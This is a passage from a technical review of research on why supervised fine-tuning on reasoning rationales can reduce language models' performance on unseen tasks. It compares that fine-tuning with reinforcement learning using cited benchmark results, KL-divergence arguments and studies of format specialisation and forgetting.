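| Reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The base model averaged 33.8 and the reinforcement-trained model 43.8. None of these imitation runs lowered the average below the base model's, and training on the large datasets from the reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning. The best mixture led reinforcement learning by 0.6 points, which is only about one standard error, though Hou and colleagues say it generalises better. The two also nearly tied on Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5.

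The averages also depend heavily on MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. After training on the small Qwen3-14B dataset, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so it must have failed to give usable answers to most questions. The near-zero score is unlikely to reflect lost knowledge, because when Ren and colleagues trained a model of the same name and size on long rationales, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 34.8 to 58.1.

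Without those two tests, the small datasets look much better. The base model averages 37.5, the model trained on Qwen3-14B solutions 41.7, the model trained on the best mixture 44.5, and the reinforcement-trained model 44.7. Most of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning over a small, well-chosen dataset therefore comes from those two tests, where answer format probably mattered a great deal.

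The large datasets included about 98,600 solutions with wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues found that adding these to about 39,600 correct solutions improved performance outside maths, perhaps because many of the wrong solutions contained sound steps before the error. So checking the final answer is not enough to ensure that a solution is useful for training, and it is not always necessary.

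The result also has a practical limitation, because the best data came mostly from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. A developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to match its results by imitation.

Hou and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of computation, training once on eight solutions per problem gave better results outside maths than training several times on fewer solutions. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' finding, but the two may be compatible. In Hou and colleagues' single pass, the model trained on each problem eight times, each time with a different solution. In Ren and colleagues' one-pass run, which did badly, it trained on each problem only once. Returning to the same problems may help, and new solutions may then be better than repeated ones.

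To explain why more solutions help, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in each solution. They found 138 methods, from substitution to the pigeonhole principle, and larger datasets included more of the rare ones. When they removed solutions that used rare methods from the training data, the trained model used those methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers instead of 108. Training therefore affects which methods a model uses, but this result doesn't show that the rare methods caused the higher scores.

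They also proved a related result for a very simple model with one attention layer and one training update. Suppose each training question can be solved by $K$ methods, but a new problem can be solved by only one of them. If at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions use that method, the fine-tuned model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$. If no more than $1/K$ of them use it, the model gives the right answer at most half the time. In the same setting, reinforcement learning works well for every method because it rewards all correct answers equally. The proof assumes that the pretrained model already links each clue in a problem to the right method, so it leaves out much of what makes real problems hard.

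### Why small models recover less

The benefits of long rationales depend on the base model. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same data for 640 updates each. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Size | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
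| 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The 14B model improved on all five tests, while the 1.7B model got slightly worse on four of them, including maths. Ren and colleagues describe the 1.7B model's gains as marginal or negative on all tests, but its MMLU-Pro score rose by 11.7 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the two smallest base models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to give a valid choice. Part of the 4B model's large gain there may therefore come from better formatting.

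The 1.7B model also never learned to finish its answers. After 640 updates, its GPQA-Diamond answers still averaged 28,200 tokens, compared with 9,000 for the 14B model. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check them, until it reached the token limit.

Short, clean solutions suited this model better. After training on the summaries, its IFEval score rose from 35.0 to 40.6 and its MATH500 score stayed about the same. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose to 27.1, though that is close to chance.

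In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar problem in instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 maths problems with long rationales from DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models only on maths, so any losses were on the kind of task in the training data.

Training on 8,000 examples lowered accuracy in every model family. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. The larger models recovered quickly with more data. Qwen2.5-14B passed its original score with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000. The smallest models didn't fully recover even with 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B ended at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B ended at 15%, down from 24%.

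Luo and colleagues argue that small models learn the style of a long rationale first. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen responses that included reflection on their own reasoning rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5B and 3B models, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

Longer responses leave more room for mistakes. If every step had a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a solution with 50 steps would be right about 61% of the time, but one with 300 steps only 5% of the time. Luo and colleagues tested this idea with random arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which require no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

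This fits the explanation, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the training changed how the model reasoned as well as how much it wrote. Long answers also don't always reduce accuracy. The recovered Qwen2.5-14B wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer and was more accurate than before training.

### New combinations of familiar steps

The size of the gap between training and test also matters. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied models that learn individual steps or short chains and must then combine them into longer ones. They derived a limit on the expected error, or risk, for the whole task. A version that allows for differences between the training steps and the test steps is

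$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(R_i + d_i\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of tokens in each step, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one token. $R_i$ is the model's risk on step $i$ as it appears in training, and $d_i$ measures how much that risk could change when the step appears in the test. If the test has the same steps as training and only their combination is new, every $d_i$ is zero. A model that is accurate on each step will then be accurate on the whole task, provided the chain isn't too long.

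Part of the risk comes from having limited training examples. For a chain of $T$ steps with $n$ examples of each step, this part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/n}$, so making the chain four times as long only doubles it. It grows this slowly because the model uses the same parameters for every step and can learn from all of them together.

The experiments used GSM8K and an artificial task involving operations on sequences of symbols. Only models trained on written steps could handle longer combinations than those in their training. They had to write down the current state of the problem as they went, so that each step included everything the next one needed.

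These shifts are much narrower than a change of task. In the bead problem, the multiplications and the final sum resemble steps in GSM8K, but finding the price of spherical beads in a table does not. $d_i$ could be large for that step, and the formula would then give little assurance about the answer. The formula doesn't predict a loss either, because it is only an upper limit and has no term for how well the base model could read tables before fine-tuning.

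### Could these conditions explain the 2023 result?

None of these experiments included a set of table problems. The closest is a small task about a table of penguins in BIG-Bench Hard, one of the 12 tests Hou and colleagues used, but they report only a single score for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. Applying the findings to TabMWP therefore means extrapolating from results on programming, science and general knowledge.

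Too little training probably doesn't explain the losses that Gou and colleagues reported. They trained the ToRA models for three passes, which would be a short run for long rationales. But the dip described above came with a sudden increase in response length, and the GSM8K and MATH solutions used for plain SFT are short. Ren and colleagues saw no deep dip when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on short summaries. When they used short human solutions, eight passes did not repair the damage.

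The quality of the solutions is a more plausible cause than human authorship, since people also wrote the GSM8K and MATH solutions. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the older model, LLaMA-2 7B, had far more to learn from simple solutions than Qwen3-14B-Base did. Plain SFT raised LLaMA-2 7B's GSM8K score by 28 points, whereas training on the NuminaMath solutions did not improve Qwen3-14B-Base even at maths.

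LLaMA-2 was also weaker at maths than most of the newer models, which might have limited what it could transfer to other tasks. If so, the 70B version should have lost less performance than the 7B version. On TabMWP, the 70B version lost slightly more after plain SFT, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

The closest evidence from tables suggests that checked rationales and extra passes may not be enough to remove the loss. Lei and colleagues used both, and their rationale-trained model still did much worse on unseen airline tables.

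## Does the harm come from imitating text the model did not write?

Most of the rationales in the experiments so far came from people or other models. Researchers call such text off-policy. On-policy text comes from the model itself while it trains, as in reinforcement learning. A popular explanation for the losses is that training on off-policy text changes a model more than the new task requires, and that the extra change harms its other abilities.

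The evidence supports the claim about change better than the claim that the harm depends on who wrote the text. Models have lost abilities by imitating their own earlier answers and have improved on unseen tasks by imitating GPT-4.

### How an unlikely word affects training

Suppose a model solving the bead problem has a 0.6 probability of starting with "The", as in "The spherical beads cost", and a 0.01 probability of starting with "Multiply". Either opening can lead to the right answer.

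The model computes a raw score $z$ for every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in each score. For the target token, with probability $p$, it is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Training moves the score in the opposite direction, so it pushes the target's score up with a strength of $1-p$.

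| First word of the training solution | Probability before training | Loss | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| "Multiply" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The push is about two and a half times as strong when the solution starts with "Multiply", although the opening word doesn't affect the maths. The same step also lowers the score of "The", the opening the model preferred.

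A large correction is sometimes useful, for example if the model gives the correct price of spherical beads a probability of 0.01. But the loss treats an unfamiliar phrase in the same way as an unfamiliar fact.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this gradient to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. A model trained on its own attempts would start with "Multiply" about once in a hundred tries, so the average push would be 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. For "The" it would be 0.6 × 0.40, or 0.24. SFT presents the target every time, however rarely the model would have written it. This multiplies the average push by $1/p$, which is 100 for "Multiply" and 1.7 for "The".

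### Why reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Huan and colleagues used to measure drift, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi^*$ the distribution it should reach, and $y$ a complete response. The two versions are

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \parallel \pi) = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

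In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) show that SFT minimises the first version and reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift minimises the second.

The first sum weights each response by how often it appears in the training data. If the model gives one of those responses a probability near zero, its term becomes very large. Training can shrink that term only by making the response more likely, along with any quirks in its wording. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses must become less likely.

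The second sum weights each response by how often the model already writes it. A correct solution that the model never writes adds nothing to the sum, so training does not push the model to learn it. Training shifts probability towards the correct responses that the model already writes. Lambert explains that the key difference is which distribution supplies the samples.

The opening words of the bead solution show how much this matters. Suppose that every solution starting with "The" or "Multiply" is correct, and that the remaining 0.39 of the probability goes to wrong solutions. Discarding the wrong solutions and rescaling the rest gives "The" a probability of 0.984 and "Multiply" 0.016. The KL divergence from the original distribution is $-\log 0.61$, or 0.49. A model that learned to always start with "Multiply" would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6.

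Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the accurate model closest to the one it started from. Neural networks generally don't meet the proof's assumptions about the set of possible models, so for them the result suggests a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

A small divergence on the new task still doesn't ensure that old abilities survive. Chen and colleagues simulated this with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one curve, the SFT-like objective forgot slightly less, as one might expect, because SFT's version of the divergence penalises a model for neglecting any part of the target. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.70 for the RL-like objective. But when the model had two curves that could move separately, the SFT-like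 objective lost 0.12 and the RL-like one almost nothing. Moving the new task further away made the RL-like objective forget too.

### What happens when the rules change?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a version with text only and one with images.

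| Task with changed rules | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps. Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT before reinforcement learning, so the first column probably shows scores for that version rather than for an untouched base model.

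A score of 1.3% in navigation looks more like a failure to use the new commands than a loss of spatial reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports a direct test of this idea in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The models learned to write "up", "down", "left" and "right", and were then told to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. When the grader still accepted the old words, success rates were close to those on the original task, so the models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instruction.

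The same team then gave the commands random names in each training example and explained the names in the prompt, which markedly improved performance with unseen commands. A search program had supplied the correct moves in both cases, so the training answers were always off-policy, yet varying the prompts removed much of the failure. Keeping the model close to its base model helped less.

These tests show how SFT can damage a model's response to instructions. Because they use variants of the training task, they provide little evidence about unrelated abilities.

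### Does drift predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then measured its average performance on six tests of unrelated abilities, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths rationales for SFT, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As the new skill improved, performance on the other tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest after maths training, where even small gains in maths came with large losses on the other tests. The ranges of learning rates for the two methods overlapped, so this comparison avoids the 50-fold difference in Huan and colleagues' experiment. On chemistry, 7B and 14B SFT models showed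 the same trade-off as the 3B model.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a very small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it only to classify digits as odd or even. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so many different models could be perfectly accurate. The next table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement accounts for.

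| Measurement | Share of variation ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Change in the model's parameters (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. This strong relationship is useful in practice because a developer can measure the divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. It doesn't explain why drift on maths problems would damage, say, instruction following, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown.

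Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test imitation itself. They calculated the set of correct labels that required the least drift and trained a model on them with SFT. That model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. A model trained with SFT on labels chosen without regard to which ones the base model was likely to produce forgot more than either. So in this small task, the harm depended on which answers the model imitated.

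### Does it help if the model writes its own training text?

Chen and colleagues compared training a model on a stronger model's answers with training it on its own. They used four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and three training tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the Countdown number game. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, MATH and two safety tests.

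The next table shows the two larger models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT answers. "Other tests" means the average change from the base model, in points.

| Base model | Training task | SFT, training task | SFT, other tests | RL, training task | RL, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
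| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

SFT lowered the average score on the other tests in all six cases, usually by much more than reinforcement learning did. Some of these losses probably come from a change in how the models respond. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's replies, Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, whereas a model that had only become worse at conversation would still win a few.

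In the self-written version, each model answered every training problem five times before training, then trained on its own correct answers. If the harm comes from imitating text the model did not write, this version should be much less harmful. The average losses on the other tests do not show that for the two smaller models.

| Base model | Training task | Stronger model's text | Own earlier text | Reinforcement learning |
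|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Models trained on their own text lost 17.2 points on average, compared with 21.2 for those trained on the stronger model's text. In three of the six cases, however, training on the model's own text caused the larger loss.

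This seems to conflict with the result from the image classifier, where the safest labels were equivalent to the base model's own answers with the wrong ones removed. This may be because a classifier chooses among ten labels, while a language model can write a solution in a vast number of ways. Five samples represent those possibilities poorly, and repeated training on them may make the model favour their exact wording. The small models' learning rate of 0.0001 was also high. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models didn't learn the new task as well, even with ten passes through the data.

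Training worked much better on text the model had just written. When Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers before each pass, the models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no more forgetting than under reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also used updated text, on chemistry questions. They continually sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, which is SFT with constantly updated text, and the results resembled those of full reinforcement learning. By contrast, adding wrong answers from another model as examples to avoid gave results like those of ordinary SFT.

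Chen and colleagues also ruled out the drift penalty as the main reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Removing the penalty made little difference except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

However, their measurements give weaker support to the idea that drift predicts forgetting. In the two smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 after learning from its own MMLU answers and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After learning from its own IFEval answers, it had a divergence of 25.0 but lost only 3.0 points. Combining tasks makes this a harder test, since SFT on Countdown produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250, but the results show that a given amount of drift can do very different amounts of damage.

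The maths experiment by Hou and colleagues gives mixed evidence. On average, Qwen2.5-7B did better on other tests after imitating a reinforcement-trained version of itself than after imitating Qwen3-14B. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, it scored 42.1 after imitating Qwen3-14B and 33.8 after imitating the reinforcement-trained version, up from 10.9 before training.

Another approach keeps the content of an outside solution but lets the model reword it. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a frozen copy of the model sees the question $x$ together with a worked solution $y$, while the copy in training sees only the question. The training minimises

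$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x, y)\right)$$

so the model practises on its own text and moves towards what it would have written with the solution in view. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places this among methods that use the model as its own teacher.

Rewording can introduce errors. *RAFT* (2026) proposes a filter that uses numerical representations of the original and reworded answers to compare their meaning. Such a filter might miss a wrong number in a table problem. Changing 3.42 to 3.41 in the bead solution makes the answer wrong but barely affects the solution's general meaning, so maths data would also need a check of the numbers.

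### Giving unlikely words less weight

Wu and colleagues kept the outside text and changed the loss. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target token at position $t$, and sg means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number and can't reduce the loss by changing it. In the bead example, the push towards "Multiply" drops from 0.99 to 0.0099, while the push towards "The" drops only from 0.40 to 0.24.

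Most of their tests measure maths performance after training on maths. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had only been pretrained, on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath. Human solutions from the same collection harmed Qwen3-14B-Base in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary SFT lowered the smaller model's OlympiadBench score from 15.9 to 12.6, while DFT raised it to 27.1. The base score may be too low, because the prompts used a chat template that pretrained models can handle poorly. The comparison between SFT and DFT is therefore more reliable than the comparison of either with the base model.

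A programming test comes closer to an unseen task. The models trained on 10,000 highly rated replies from UltraFeedback, a general collection of requests and responses, and then wrote programs in eight languages.

| Base model (pretrained only) | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.4 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.8 | 57.6 | 62.3 |

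DFT scored above both the base model and SFT each time. But ordinary SFT did very little harm on average, so the test is better evidence of DFT's extra gains than of its ability to prevent losses. The largest SFT loss was in Python, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 63.4 to 54.9, while DFT reached 67.7. The Python test has only 164 problems, and the fall is about 1.6 standard errors.

DFT also makes it harder for a model to learn answers it was unlikely to give before fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised the score from 31.2 to 36.6, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. A model that often takes a price from the wrong row of a table could have the same problem, since the correct price would be an unlikely token and DFT would give it little weight.

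### Mixing in other data

Developers can also add examples of other tasks to the training data, so that the loss rises if the model gets worse at them. This addresses the drift that harms those tasks, whether or not the model wrote the rationales.

There is little clear evidence on how well mixing in other data works for rationale fine-tuning. WizardMath-70B scored below its base model on TabMWP even though its training data included some general conversations, but there was no version without them for comparison. Zhou and colleagues also mixed maths with general conversations, but they didn't compare the results with the base model. Cheng and colleagues found the clearest benefit in their tool-use experiment, where adding text-only solutions prevented most of the drop in performance without an interpreter. Those solutions gave the model practice in the ability it was losing, which general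 conversations might not do for table problems.

### The same text can help first and harm later

The effect of off-policy text changes during training, which would be hard to explain if such text were harmful in itself. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the card game with SFT and then reinforcement learning. During SFT, the models' scores with the changed values for the jack, queen and king rose at first and then fell, while their scores under the original rules kept improving.

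| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

Reinforcement learning recovered about three quarters of the drop in Llama's score and nearly all of the drop in Qwen's. The scores are consistent with a test of 234 problems. If that is the size, Llama's drop is 2.7 standard errors and Qwen's is 0.7, so only Llama provides good evidence of forgetting. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also tends to exaggerate any later drop.

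Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores abilities that SFT had disrupted, and that it can't do so after too much SFT. This limits what we can learn from the experiment by Chu and colleagues, which used the model from the end of SFT for its comparison. A model from earlier in SFT might have done as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning.

The internal changes also suggest that the lost ability was still recoverable. Jin and colleagues split each of the model's weight matrices into directions and strengths:

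$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. Fine-tuning barely changed the strengths but rotated the directions. Restoring the base model's directions in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70 to 80% of performance under the changed rules. SFT and reinforcement learning rotated the directions by similar amounts overall, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the size of a parameter change poorly predicts how much a model forgets.

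*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, extends the work to long maths rationales and six tests outside maths. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.3 at its best SFT checkpoint, 51.1 at the end of SFT, and 54.6 after reinforcement learning. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 61.4 at the best checkpoint to 52.1 at the end of SFT and was still only 52.3 after reinforcement learning. These losses are relative to the best checkpoint, so they don't show whether the model ended up worse than its base model.

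Ren and colleagues' matched comparison also counts against the off-policy explanation. Fine-tuning on long rationales from a stronger model raised every score and beat a weak run of reinforcement learning.

### Why did GPT-4's solutions help ToRA?

The ToRA models learned entirely from text that their LLaMA-2 base models had not written. That text came from GPT-4 and from CodeLLaMA models trained on GPT-4's solutions. Yet the ToRA models scored well above their base models on TabMWP.

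The interpreter can't account for all of this, since most of the 70B model's gain came from training. Training on off-policy text can therefore greatly improve performance on an unseen kind of problem. The training may also have done damage that the test couldn't detect, such as the loss of word-only reasoning that Cheng and colleagues found after training on tool use.

The solutions used for plain SFT were also off-policy, but people wrote them, and LLaMA-2 was pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. It may have assigned higher probability to short solutions to school problems than to GPT-4's alternation of words and code. If so, the off-policy explanation would predict more harm from ToRA's data than from the plain rationales, but on tables the plain rationales did more harm. Gou and colleagues did not report these probabilities, so the comparison can't show how much of plain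 SFT's small loss came from unfamiliar text.

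## Does the harm come from what the rationales contain?

Fine-tuning on rationales teaches a model more than maths. Every solution in GSM8K ends in a number, so a model that imitates these solutions gets no practice at choosing from a list of options. It may also pick up the writer's habits, or tie a general method to one problem's numbers.

If one of these side effects causes the losses, changing the training text while keeping the same problems should reduce the losses. If rationales contribute at all, a model fine-tuned without them should lose less.

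### Learning one layout of answer

The idea that a model can overfit to a layout is older than the ToRA paper. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task in which the model answers "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 updates, it answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False", even though the prompt included a solved trivia question. They call this format specialisation.

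Their remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The first freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable numbers placed before the input. The second freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt attached. The soft prompt is meant to absorb the format, so that a developer can remove the prompt when using the model for other tasks.

| Test | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
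|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (training task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (a similar task) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE reduced scores on trivia, summarization and translation to almost zero but improved the score on CB, which has the same kind of answer as RTE. ProMoT learned RTE equally well and kept the trivia and summarization scores. The order of ProMoT's training stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score was only 0.75.

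They also measured when the model learns the format. They shuffled the RTE labels at random, so the model could learn only that the answer is one of two words. At the start of training, the gradient from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient from the real data, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 updates, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model learned to give one of the two answers before it learned which one to give.

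The RTE targets contain no rationales, so this experiment can't show that rationales cause format specialisation. It is also an extreme case, since rationales vary far more than a choice between two words.

### Hidden or erased?

ProMoT's results suggest that a model can learn a new task without losing its other abilities. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance where the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

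Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a mechanism for this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small language model on invented biographies until it could recall two sets of facts, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw A again, and then slowly declined.

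To explain the collapse, they built a simpler model in which all questions have some structure in common. Early in fine-tuning, the internal state $h$ for each old fact changes at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of structure that the questions share and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the states move together. They keep their positions relative to one another, but the shared movement favours the kind of answer found in the new data, and the answers in A lose out.

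The recovery comes from a normalisation step, which rescales each state to a fixed size. As the shared part grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so training reverses the shift. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the collapse disappeared and only slow forgetting remained. This might help explain why one-word verdicts did more damage than longer answers in Deng and Mihalcea's table experiments. But the experiments that showed the collapse tested recall of facts, and reasoning may behave differently. For instance, Ren and colleagues found a similar-looking dip and recovery with long rationales, but it probably occurred because responses reached the length limit.

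### How much of a loss can format explain?

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a company study of Greek-language reasoning, tests rationales more directly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that already reasoned before answering, but not in Greek. The training data included about 59,000 examples with rationales and a similar number of ordinary replies.

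The prompts asked for the answer on a separate final line, but the fine-tuned models often left that line out. The next table shows Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before and after training. The last column counts only responses that included the line. The logic figures are averages over the three labels, so that guessing the most common label gives no advantage.

| Questions | Score | Answer line missing | Score when the line is present |
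|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.9 → 83.3 | 3.3% → 18.2% | 96.0 → 95.8 |
| Common sense | 82.4 → 75.8 | 0.5% → 22.9% | 82.8 → 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 → 37.3 | 0.2% → 46.3% | 42.7 → 39.5 |

Among responses that include the line, the loss in maths almost disappears, and the other two losses shrink by about two fifths. This comparison may make the fine-tuned model look better than it is, because the model could be omitting the line more often on questions it is likely to get wrong. Reinforcement learning afterwards cut the overall share of responses missing the line from 24% to 2.5%, so the model could relearn the format.

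In an earlier round of experiments, all 12 fine-tuned versions had scored lower on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated 300 of these questions and asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned model scored 1.7 points higher than the original model. They conclude that the ability was never lost. With 300 questions, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to say only that the loss disappeared. The new prompt also removed the written reasoning. The models may have kept their common sense but become worse at using it in a long response, which would still matter to a user who wants the reasoning.

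Their study also shows how much scores can vary between training runs. They trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The weakest run left out the answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The 7.7-point range in scores is larger than any of plain SFT's losses on TabMWP, though it could be smaller for LLaMA-2 and a different test.

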